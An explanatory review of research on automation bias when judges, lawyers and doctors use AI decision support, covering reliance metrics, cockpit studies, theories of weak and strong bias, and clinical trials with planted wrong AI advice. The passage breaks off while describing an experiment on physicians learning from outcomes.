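# Automation bias in legal and medical decision support: how AI advice is presented, who visibly answers for the decision, and who is responsible for it

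## How professionals use AI advice, and how reliance on it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of attending to available evidence against it. The subject has become more important as judges, lawyers and doctors have begun making decisions with advice from software. Decision support is software that gives a professional a prediction, recommendation or draft but leaves a human with the formal power to decide. The final decision-maker is the person with formal authority to accept, change or reject the advice. An arrangement has a human in the loop if a person must review or approve the output before it takes effect.

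The usual argument for keeping a human involved is that the human will catch the machine's mistakes. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that this assumes people can tell right advice from wrong, and in experiments they often cannot. Their chances of telling the difference depend a lot on the job.

### A judge, a radiologist and a lawyer

At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge has to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires no deposit. This choice does not fully determine who goes free, since some people pay the cash and some with a signature bond stay in jail because another authority wants them held. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which the judge also received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a randomly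 selected share of cases.

According to *How the PSA Works*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which publishes the guidance on the score, the PSA adds up points for nine factors, such as age, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. It produces a score from 1 to 6 for the likelihood of missing court, another for the likelihood of a new arrest, and a flag for violence. In Dane County, a fixed formula turns these results into a recommendation of cash bail or signature bond.

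The judge can check much of this. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) require every report to list the person's result on all nine factors, so a judge or defence lawyer can compare them with the court record. The judge also has facts that the formula doesn't use, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, *Man and Machine*, 2026). The judge makes the order, but nobody can check at the hearing whether the prediction will come true.

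*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested an AI tool with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays of dogs. The screen shows the X-ray beside a list of 33 possible findings, each with a likelihood from the image classifier, and a red triangle marks every finding at 60% or more. The radiologist can zoom in on the X-ray, change its contrast and ask a colleague for a second opinion. The display gives no reasons for the likelihoods, though, so checking them means reading the image again. The radiologist enters each finding as present or absent, and in ordinary practice signs the report.

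The lawyer's case is messier. A lawyer asks a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text, for a memo on whether a client's claim comes too late. The LLM returns several pages of prose with statements of law, citations and a conclusion, but usually no score. The lawyer can look up every cited case, but that takes much of the time the memo was supposed to save. Prose can also sound sourced without giving the reader a source to open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from logs of general chatbot use and found that 31.9% of answers contained language invoking research, experts or some other authority, while only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

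A lawyer signs whatever goes to court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned attorneys who had filed a brief citing fictitious authorities from an AI system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of non-existent citations at six.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the user's belief that the system will serve its purpose, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the advice, and researchers measure it by whether the decision follows the advice. A radiologist who is short of time may accept flags she doubts. A judge who trusts the PSA may still override it for a defendant with unusual circumstances. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and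 self-confidence also affect what people do.

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right advice that a person rejects.

Calibration is how closely stated or felt confidence matches how often the advice is right. It applies to both the tool and its user. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the standard example for a risk score, that about 10% of people with a predicted 10% chance of reoffending should go on to reoffend. They add that very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report any measure of calibration. A user is well calibrated if nine in ten of the flags she feels 90% sure about turn out to be right. Displaying a percentage doesn't guarantee that the tool or its user is calibrated. Fogliato and colleagues warned their radiologists, in lay terms, that the tool's likelihoods might not correspond to real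 frequencies.

Even well-calibrated AI advice is sometimes wrong. Suppose a well-calibrated classifier gives a 90% probability of a fracture and the radiologist finds nothing on the image against it. Following the advice is sensible, but in one in ten such cases there will be no fracture. In hindsight, that case counts as over-reliance, although the radiologist neglected no contrary evidence and so showed no automation bias. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, criticise on related grounds the common standard that people should follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. They instead compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

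### An example with 100 cases

Suppose that an AI system gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases, and two professionals each work through the same 100 cases with its advice. Assume that a professional who rejects wrong advice always reaches the right answer. This must be true when there are only two options. When there are more, the assumption can overstate the professionals' accuracy, because a doctor can reject one wrong diagnosis and choose another.

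| | Professional A | Professional B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 76 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Follows wrong advice | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 25% |
| Right final answers | 76 + 8 = 84 | 60 + 16 = 76 |

A follows three in five of the system's wrong recommendations and B follows only one in five, yet A is more accurate. A also does better than the system alone, which would get 80 of the 100 cases right, while B does worse than the system. So the less biased user can be the less accurate one, in this case because right advice is four times as common as wrong advice. B makes eight fewer errors than A from following wrong advice, but sixteen more from rejecting right advice.

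The ranking depends on how often the system is right. If both kept their habits while the system got worse, they would tie once it was right in two cases out of three, and below that B would do better. The ranking also assumes that all errors are equally bad. If following wrong advice does more than twice the harm of rejecting right advice, B is the better professional to have even when the system is right 80% of the time. Accuracy alone can't settle which of the two a hospital should prefer, because a missed tumour and an unnecessary follow-up scan do different amounts of harm.

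Guo and colleagues separate two sources of loss that a single accuracy figure combines: relying on advice too much or too little overall, and failing to tell good advice from bad. Their split can be applied roughly to A and B. The advice is right 80 times, so A, who follows it 88 times, must accept at least 8 wrong answers and can get at most 92 cases right. B follows it only 64 times, so B must reject at least 16 right answers and can get at most 84. Each loses another eight cases by failing to tell good advice from bad, so B's extra loss comes entirely from rejecting advice too often.

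Whether A over-relies depends on the test. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three possible tests. Under the first, reliance is excessive if people accept advice more often than the system is right. A's reliance is excessive by this test, because A accepts 88% of the advice and the system is right 80% of the time. Under the second, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice, which A doesn't do (60% against 95%). The third compares how often people take wrong advice when they would have been right alone with how often they take right advice when they would have been wrong alone. We can't apply this test to A because the table doesn't record what A thought before seeing the advice.

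### The advice experiment

The standard experiment provides that missing information. Psychologists call the set-up a judge-advisor system, where "judge" means anyone who decides. The participant studies a case alone and gives a first answer, often with a confidence rating, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. The experimenter knows the correct answer, and so knows when the advice is wrong.

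*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two situations that show how people rely on AI advice. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, switching to the AI's answer is correct reliance and not switching is a missed chance. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct and switching is the clearest form of over-reliance, because the person has given up a right answer on the AI's advice. Researchers report the share of correct choices in each situation. They exclude cases where the first answer already matches the advice, because the agreement may be coincidence. Some of A's twelve wrong acceptances, for example, might be mistakes A would have made without the advice.

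Asking people for an answer before showing them advice helps isolate the advice's effect, but it is a weaker guide to routine work in clinics and courts, partly because giving a first answer changes how people use the advice. Fogliato and colleagues assigned some radiologists to see the AI's output together with the X-ray and others to commit to provisional findings first. Those who had committed agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their findings when it differed. The study had only 19 participants, and the researchers had picked images on which experts tended to disagree. Still, if the result carries over, experiments that ask for a first answer will understate reliance in workplaces where the advice arrives together with the case. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent human judgement beforehand.

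Another problem is that experiments on reliance rarely recruit people with relevant expertise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and twenty used lay people or crowd workers. A crowd worker who misjudges a stranger's risk of rearrest doesn't put their career at risk, and the mistake doesn't affect a real patient or defendant. Twenty of the 22 experiments asked participants for a first answer before showing them the advice, and seven simulated the AI.

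Experiments can also give people feedback that they don't get at work. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with an LLM that had argued for either right or wrong answers in earlier rounds. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they went along with the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. A bail judge's situation is much closer to the condition without feedback. If a defendant stays in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have come back to court. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem, because the decisions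 under study determine which outcomes can be observed. It affects researchers as much as judges, since over-reliance is hard to measure when no one knows which advice was wrong.

The lawyer's memo fits the method worst of all. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that LLM output can be partly correct. A lawyer may keep four paragraphs, rewrite a fifth and delete a citation, and neither "followed" nor "rejected" describes that very well.

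### Why agreement rates and trust questionnaires mislead

Agreement is the easiest thing for a court or hospital to count, but it is a poor measure of whether people rely on advice appropriately. In the same 100 cases, a professional who agrees with the system 80 times might have accepted all 80 right answers and rejected all 20 wrong ones, for a perfect score. Another who also agrees 80 times might have accepted 60 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, for a score of 60.

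High agreement with advice doesn't necessarily mean that the advice had any influence. In Dane County, the researchers calculated the PSA recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only some. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases where it was shown and 69.9% of cases where it wasn't. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore attribute a difference of 5.6 percentage points to the advice, with a standard error of 2.0. This is a net figure, so some decisions may have moved away from the recommendation, but it would be badly wrong to read the 75.5% as deference to the score.

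Trust questionnaires have a different weakness, because people rate the system as a whole but decide case by case whether to follow it. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that trust was positively correlated with agreement across all participants but accounted for only about 18% of the variation in it. Within each of the three explanation groups the correlation was negative, though in one of them it was not distinguishable from zero, so the pooled figure is hard to rely on. Even a dependable link between trust and agreement would not show whether people follow the system when it is wrong. Professional A might reasonably rate the system six out of seven for trustworthiness because it is right four times in five, and the rating would not show that A had followed it in 12 of the 20 cases where it was wrong.

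## What automation bias is and what it is not

An over-reliance rate measures how often people follow wrong advice but not why they do it. Automation bias is one possible reason, and its classic definition comes from research on pilots.

### The definition from cockpit research

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots on simulated flights in computerised cockpits. They defined automation bias as the errors of omission and commission people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation despite available contrary evidence. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, even though other evidence showed that action was needed. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*,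 give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan. A radiologist who overlooks a visible tumour because the software left it unmarked also makes an omission error.

Taken literally, this definition covers only errors. A lawyer who never looks up the citations in an AI memo would not show automation bias until one of them turned out to be false. The definition in Cummings (2004), which Jovchevski and colleagues quote, also covers the habit of not checking. It says the bias occurs when someone accepts a computer's solution as correct and so disregards contradictory information or doesn't search for it.

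An earlier simulation of an engine fire illustrates a commission error. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, compared crews using electronic checklists with crews using the traditional paper one. The automated display indicated that one engine was badly damaged, while the ordinary instruments pointed to the other. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of pilots with the automated checklist followed its advice and shut down the engine that was not on fire. With the traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. Both figures are needed to judge the automated checklist's effect, because some pilots chose the wrong engine without it. The researchers also concluded that crews gather less information when they carry out the steps from memory, so relying on memory can also take the place of looking at the instruments.

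People overlook things without software too, so it is unclear whether omission errors in particular are caused by the aid. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise have caught. Eighty students did a simplified flying task in which they steered, watched four gauges and followed their position on a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told them the aid could fail but the gauges and map were always accurate.

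On six of the 100 events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. They knew the instruments were perfect, so these choices can't be defended as a sensible weighing of two sources. An aid can still reduce the total number of errors while causing new ones. Students with the aid got more of the 100 events right overall (88.67 against 83.68), about the same as the aid's own 88.

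### A shortcut or too much trust

One explanation is that people use the automated cue as a shortcut. Checking takes effort, which people tend to avoid, and a recommendation gives them an answer without the search. On this account, they needn't believe that the machine is especially authoritative. The other explanation is overtrust, where people think the system is more reliable than it is. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Explaining to participants why the aid might err raised their trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

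If automation bias occurs because people don't look for contrary evidence, showing them that evidence should eliminate it. But if it occurs because they trust the machine too much, they may still follow its advice after seeing the evidence.

Skitka tested this with written scenarios. In one, based on the 1992 engine fire, a computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. Students chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. A score of +1 meant always following the computer and −1 always following the gauges, so someone with no preference would average zero. The 70 students averaged 0.01. Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear reactor gave −0.01 and 0.04. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they check and then discount what they find.

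That conclusion is a bit too strong. The scenarios printed a reliability figure beside each source, so the choice was largely a matter of picking the larger number. A radiologist has no such figure for her own eyesight. The averages also hide differences between people. In the engine scenario, the students fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges, so some of them did favour automated information when they could see both sources.

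The scenarios also revealed a confound in the earlier simulator work, where the aid typically recommended action and the instruments indicated that none was needed. Some apparent deference to the aid may therefore have been a preference for action. In the car and reactor scenarios, students leaned towards whichever source recommended action, computer or gauge. That preference can't explain the engine fire result, because following either source meant shutting down an engine.

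Better evidence comes from experiments that record whether people check. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which an automated aid diagnosed faults. Participants had to click on the system's readings to see them, and two to four readings were enough to verify the diagnosis of most faults. In two earlier studies they review, 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Those participants had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and only a minority made the error after viewing all the readings they needed.

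So failure to check probably accounts for most commission errors in simulators. Trust may still matter, because a person who thinks the aid is nearly infallible has little reason to check it. In Skitka's flying task, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate made more errors of both kinds, and so did those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the monitoring. They answered these questions after the task, so their ratings may partly describe how they had already behaved. People also don't skip the check just because they forget. In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka added "Verify" to the aid's directives for half of them, and it made no difference to how many wrong directives they followed.

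### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues turn the two explanations into two kinds of bias. In weak automation bias, the user acts on the cue, or on its absence, without checking accessible evidence against it. In strong automation bias, the user has attended to that evidence and follows the cue anyway. Manzey and colleagues had already drawn much the same distinction between unchecked and discounted evidence. Their experiments also suggested a third possibility, that the user opens the right reading but doesn't take in what it shows, which they compare to looking without seeing.

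Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if a person with the expertise expected in the role can recognise that it contradicts the advice without unreasonable time or effort. A discrepancy on page 900 of a patient's file isn't accessible if the doctor has four minutes to read the file.

Weak bias is easy to find, but strong bias is more contested, and the main example Jovchevski and colleagues give shows why. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, they replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38, about 7% of all 560 estimates, as strong automation bias.

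But the pathologists did the same thing in all 67 cases. They had an opinion, saw a different one from the AI and switched. Calling 38 of those switches biased and 29 not biased sorts them by how they turned out, which the pathologists couldn't have known when they switched. The 67 switches are more informative taken together. More of them hurt than helped, which is some evidence that these pathologists trusted the AI too much when it disagreed with them.

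A trust game run by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) is a clearer example. Participants studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated when given no advice, and 44% did when given advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Those who cooperated had formed a definite view from the evidence and then acted against it. This may not hold for a judge or doctor deciding a real case.

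### Is it wrong to defer to the system?

Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak bias in high-stakes work as a form of negligence, because the professional could and should have checked, and exposed someone else to an avoidable risk. That complaint doesn't fit strong bias as well, because the professional did check. They argue that strong bias is wrong instead because it interferes with the professional's autonomy and with a duty to exercise judgement.

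Their argument about autonomy starts with a radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign, which would mean discharging the patient. She sees that the nodule has spiky edges and knows that the patient has smoked for years, both well-established warning signs. She concludes that the nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient anyway because she regards the software as the higher authority. On many philosophical accounts, people who act on beliefs they could easily recognise as incompatible are not governing themselves.

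As Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't cover a radiologist who is unsure of her reading and trusts the software more, since she is acting on what she believes. For her they add a different requirement, that she be able to revise her trust. One bad output needn't change her view of a system that is usually right. But if she keeps giving up correct judgements for incorrect outputs and her trust never changes, there is reason to doubt that she is exercising that ability. Jovchevski and colleagues also blame the workplace. Doctors who must justify every departure from the software's advice, but never their acceptance of it, may gradually stop seeing themselves as having the authority to decide.

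The argument about duty borrows from the debate over autonomous weapons. Opponents of such weapons hold that a machine can't appreciate the worth of a human life, so a human must make the moral judgement before anyone is killed. Putting a human in the loop achieves this only if the human makes that judgement. Someone who followed an output they saw was probably wrong can defend the decision only by saying that the system has been reliable in the past. That is a reason about the system, while the duty is to give reasons about the person affected. Jovchevski and colleagues find the resulting error more troubling than the same error made by a system that was openly given the power to decide.

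One objection is that professionals should defer to software that judges better than they do, since a patient gains nothing from a radiologist's independence if it leads to more errors. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deference can be rational, particularly when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks they can't verify or would need unreasonably long to assess. But they deny that low confidence in one's own judgement always excuses deference. Their example is a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with irregular income is creditworthy. The AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows the AI was trained on too few people with irregular incomes, yet defers because it has usually been accurate.

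The loan officer is biased because he knows a specific reason to distrust the system in this case and ignores it. Most professionals who defer have no such reason. Suppose a hospital's records show that when the software classifies a nodule as benign and a radiologist considers it suspicious, the software is right seven times in ten. A radiologist with no further information about her case should believe that the nodule is probably benign. She can consistently think that the image looks suspicious to her and that the software is more likely to be right, just as a family doctor can defer to a cardiologist. The autonomy argument is weak in her case.

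She still shouldn't discharge the patient. Three in ten of these patients have a nodule that isn't benign, and a follow-up scan does far less harm than a missed cancer. She can accept the software's judgment of what the nodule probably is without following its recommendation. Much of what seems wrong with the radiologist in the original example is that she treats a probable answer as certain, and objecting to that doesn't require a theory of autonomy.

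The duty argument is stronger, but its force depends on why the institution wants a human there. If a hospital employs radiologists to reduce errors, they should defer whenever deferring reduces errors. A bail judge arguably also has to give the defendant reasons that concern the defendant's own case. The fact that a score is usually right is not such a reason. A judge who sees strong evidence against the score but follows it because it is usually right has failed the defendant, and a more accurate score would not fix that failure.

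### Complacency, aversion, selective adherence and overwork

Complacency is poor monitoring of an automated process. Researchers measure it by whether people detect fewer malfunctions than they would under manual control. A nurse who stops glancing at an infusion pump is complacent, while one who enters the dose recommended by software without reading the chart shows automation bias. These tasks differ, but the psychology behind them may be the same. Manzey and colleagues argue that following advice without cross-checking it corresponds directly to complacency, and Jovchevski and colleagues see a large overlap between complacency and weak automation bias.

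Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes automation bias as relying on an algorithm more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion as discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence for relying on it. People can show both, at different times or with different systems. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task with AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice.

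The study coded rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion and following wrong advice as automation bias, but its measurements don't show that people responded this way because the advice came from software. According to research by Logg and colleagues, discussed in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people give their own assessments more weight than anyone else's and may take an algorithm's advice more readily than a person's. Someone who rejects correct advice from software might also have rejected it from a colleague, and wrong advice can mislead people whatever its source.

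Selective adherence means following algorithmic advice when it fits one's existing beliefs about a group of people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments with between 605 and 1,345 participants each. Contrary to what automation bias predicts, participants overrode the algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but they selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. Lowering everyone's trust in the system would do little about a caseworker who trusts it only when it confirms a prejudice. Measuring how often she agrees with it overall wouldn't reveal the problem either, because she may reject as much advice as anyone else.

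Overwork can produce the same decisions as automation bias without any bias in the worker. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes a warning that people may "rubber stamp" an algorithm's decision because they lack the time, context or skills to decide properly. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias. The boundary is blurry, though, because ordinary time pressure also makes people rely more on advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the AI's prediction influenced pathologists' final estimates more when they were under time pressure. A hurried doctor who follows the advice may be biased, but only if they could still have opened the chart.

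### Five hard cases

Suppose a doctor prescribes two drugs together because the prescribing software gives no warning, and the drugs interact badly. No reference work or record available to her lists the interaction. This isn't automation bias, because she had no contrary evidence to neglect. Even if she has a bad habit of never checking anything, the habit didn't cause this error, because checking wouldn't have revealed the interaction.

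*A reviewer has a few seconds to approve or reject each recommendation.* Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli military analysts sometimes spent only seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify a target or act on what they found, Jovchevski and colleagues call this wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not automation bias. The main fault then lies with whoever set the pace. If reviewers had ten minutes per case but still approved each one in five seconds, the diagnosis would be weak bias.

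Suppose a lawyer files a brief with citations that an LLM invented. Checking citations is part of a lawyer's job, and a search for each case would have exposed the problem. If the lawyer didn't search because the LLM's memo looked finished, that is weak bias. If the lawyer searched, found nothing and filed the brief anyway, assuming the LLM had access to something the database lacked, that is strong bias. It is hard to defend as deference to a better judge, because a legal database is much better evidence of whether a case exists than a chatbot's answer.

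Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. If a judge follows a score against good evidence for this reason, her decision looks like a textbook commission error, but she is protecting herself rather than overtrusting the tool. She also isn't using it as a shortcut, since she has looked at the evidence and understood it. Teaching her about the tool's weaknesses wouldn't help, because she already knows them.

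*A radiologist examines an X-ray after the software has found no fracture, and misses one that is plainly visible.* This fits the looking-without-seeing effect best. She consulted the evidence, so it isn't quite weak bias, and she never noticed the fracture, so she didn't override it. But a single case can't establish the effect, because radiologists also miss visible fractures when they work alone. One would have to compare how often she misses such fractures with and without the software's negative result, as Skitka did with the six events that the flight aid failed to announce.

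## What happens when clinicians get wrong advice from AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured how wrong advice affects doctors by planting errors in ChatGPT-4o's advice in a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and later appeared in NEJM AI.

### A trial with planted errors

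Every physician had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult ChatGPT's unmodified recommendations, while the other half could consult a version in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. Consulting the advice was optional, and everyone could also use ordinary reference sources. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

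Three physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

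These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because the second group also got sound advice in three cases. If their scores didn't fall in those cases, the whole loss came from the other three, at about 28 points per case. Physicians who never opened the recommendations presumably lost nothing, so the loss would be larger among those who did.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show that the errors left physicians worse off than they would have been alone. Another trial in Pakistan, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives some reason to doubt that they did. It gave 58 physicians, who had also had AI training, 75 minutes to work through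 up to six cases. Those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, and those who could also use an LLM scored 71.4%. The physicians who had errors in half their advice scored 73.3%, close to the LLM group and well above the group without one. The comparison is loose, because the cases may have differed in difficulty. But the 14-point gap may measure how much of the AI's help the errors took away, rather than harm compared with having no AI.

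### Would the same errors from a colleague do as much damage?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that bad information misleads people whatever its source. A wrong diagnosis in a referral letter, for example, can also mislead a doctor. Qazi and colleagues compared correct AI advice with wrong AI advice, so their result shows that the content of the advice matters, but not that automation does.

To separate the effect of wrong advice from the effect of its source, a trial would need additional groups who receive the same recommendations, word for word, under the name of a human expert. If, for example, wrong advice lowers physicians' scores by 14 points whether it comes from an AI or the expert, the drop is an effect of ordinary misinformation. If scores fall by 14 points with the AI and 5 with the expert, the other 9 points are due to the source. A group with no advice would show whether wrong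 advice makes physicians perform worse than they would unaided.

Sánchez reviews an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. In Klingbeil's trust game, by contrast, participants followed advice labelled as an AI's but not advice labelled as a human expert's. The physician experiment is much closer to the question here because it involved diagnosing patients.

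The objection doesn't rule out automation bias, though. A doctor who neglects contrary evidence because of the software's recommendation shows this bias, even if she would defer to a colleague the same way. Researchers can't tell from a final score whether a physician never looked at the contrary evidence or looked and found the AI more convincing. To detect the bias, they would have to record whether physicians examined the details of the case that contradicted the recommendation, as Manzey and colleagues recorded which readings people opened in their simulator.

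Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also argue that the right response to advice depends on whether the AI or the doctor is more accurate and whether they make different mistakes. The possible answers combine into four zones, each requiring a different habit.

| | Doctor and AI make the same mistakes | Doctor and AI make different mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| AI is more accurate | Accept the AI's answer, since a doctor's review adds little | Accept the AI's answer by default, and review for the errors a doctor is good at spotting |
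| Doctor is more accurate | Rely on the doctor, and take no comfort when the AI agrees | Rely on the doctor, and look again when the AI disagrees |

Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right and a doctor working alone gets 75. If the doctor's 25 errors include all ten of the AI's, they disagree 15 times and the AI is right every time, so every override introduces an error. If their errors don't overlap, they disagree 35 times, and the AI is right in 25 of those cases and the doctor in 10. A doctor who always knew which of them was right would then score 100. But to do better than accepting all of the AI's advice, she has to resolve more than 25 of the 35 disagreements (71%) correctly.

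The physicians in Qazi's trial had reason to think they were in the top row. In the other Pakistani trial, the LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than physicians using it. Accepting advice from the ChatGPT they knew was a sensible habit, but the researchers then made the advice wrong half the time. With advice like that, the same habit could lead to a wrong diagnosis for a patient. Such physicians need a way to notice when the advice is worse than usual. In a later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, confidence signals beside the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

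### How much does experience protect?

The best-known earlier figures come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez also reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. To make the product seem credible, the first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

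| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong, but their accuracy was still 37 percentage points lower than with correct suggestions. A small 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that training level was strongly protective, though the residents read descriptions of images rather than the images themselves.

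Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with right ones, so, as in Qazi's trial, we can't tell how much of the drop came from wrong advice doing harm and how much from right advice helping. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) also measured accuracy without AI. In that study, 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 photographs of eardrums on their own, then saw the whole set again with probabilities from a made-up AI. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%. On the three images where the AI was wrong, it fell from 41% to 25%, so the wrong advice made participants less accurate than they had been alone.

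Accuracy on those three images fell from 56% to 36% among doctors with at least 11 years of experience, and from 35% to 17% among students. The experienced doctors finished higher mainly because they started higher. They lost slightly more percentage points than the students, but kept a larger share of their initial accuracy.

More worryingly, contradictory advice changed participants' answers about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. They corrected 51% of their wrong first answers when the AI was right, and abandoned 54% of their right first answers when the AI was wrong. The AI improved overall accuracy because it was right on 18 of the 21 images, and participants' ability to tell good advice from bad contributed very little. Some of the switching was inconsistency, since participants also abandoned 9% of the right answers that the AI agreed with. The AI was wrong on only three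 images, which is too few for a precise estimate, and those three were harder than the rest even without the AI.

Advice can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Having results without the AI makes it possible to attribute the extra misses to the missing prompts. However, the researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, so the readers met far more of them than they would in a clinic.

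### Physicians who didn't learn from outcomes

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors recognize a bad AI system from their patients' outcomes, using two experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

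The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. In the second, the treatment did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100.

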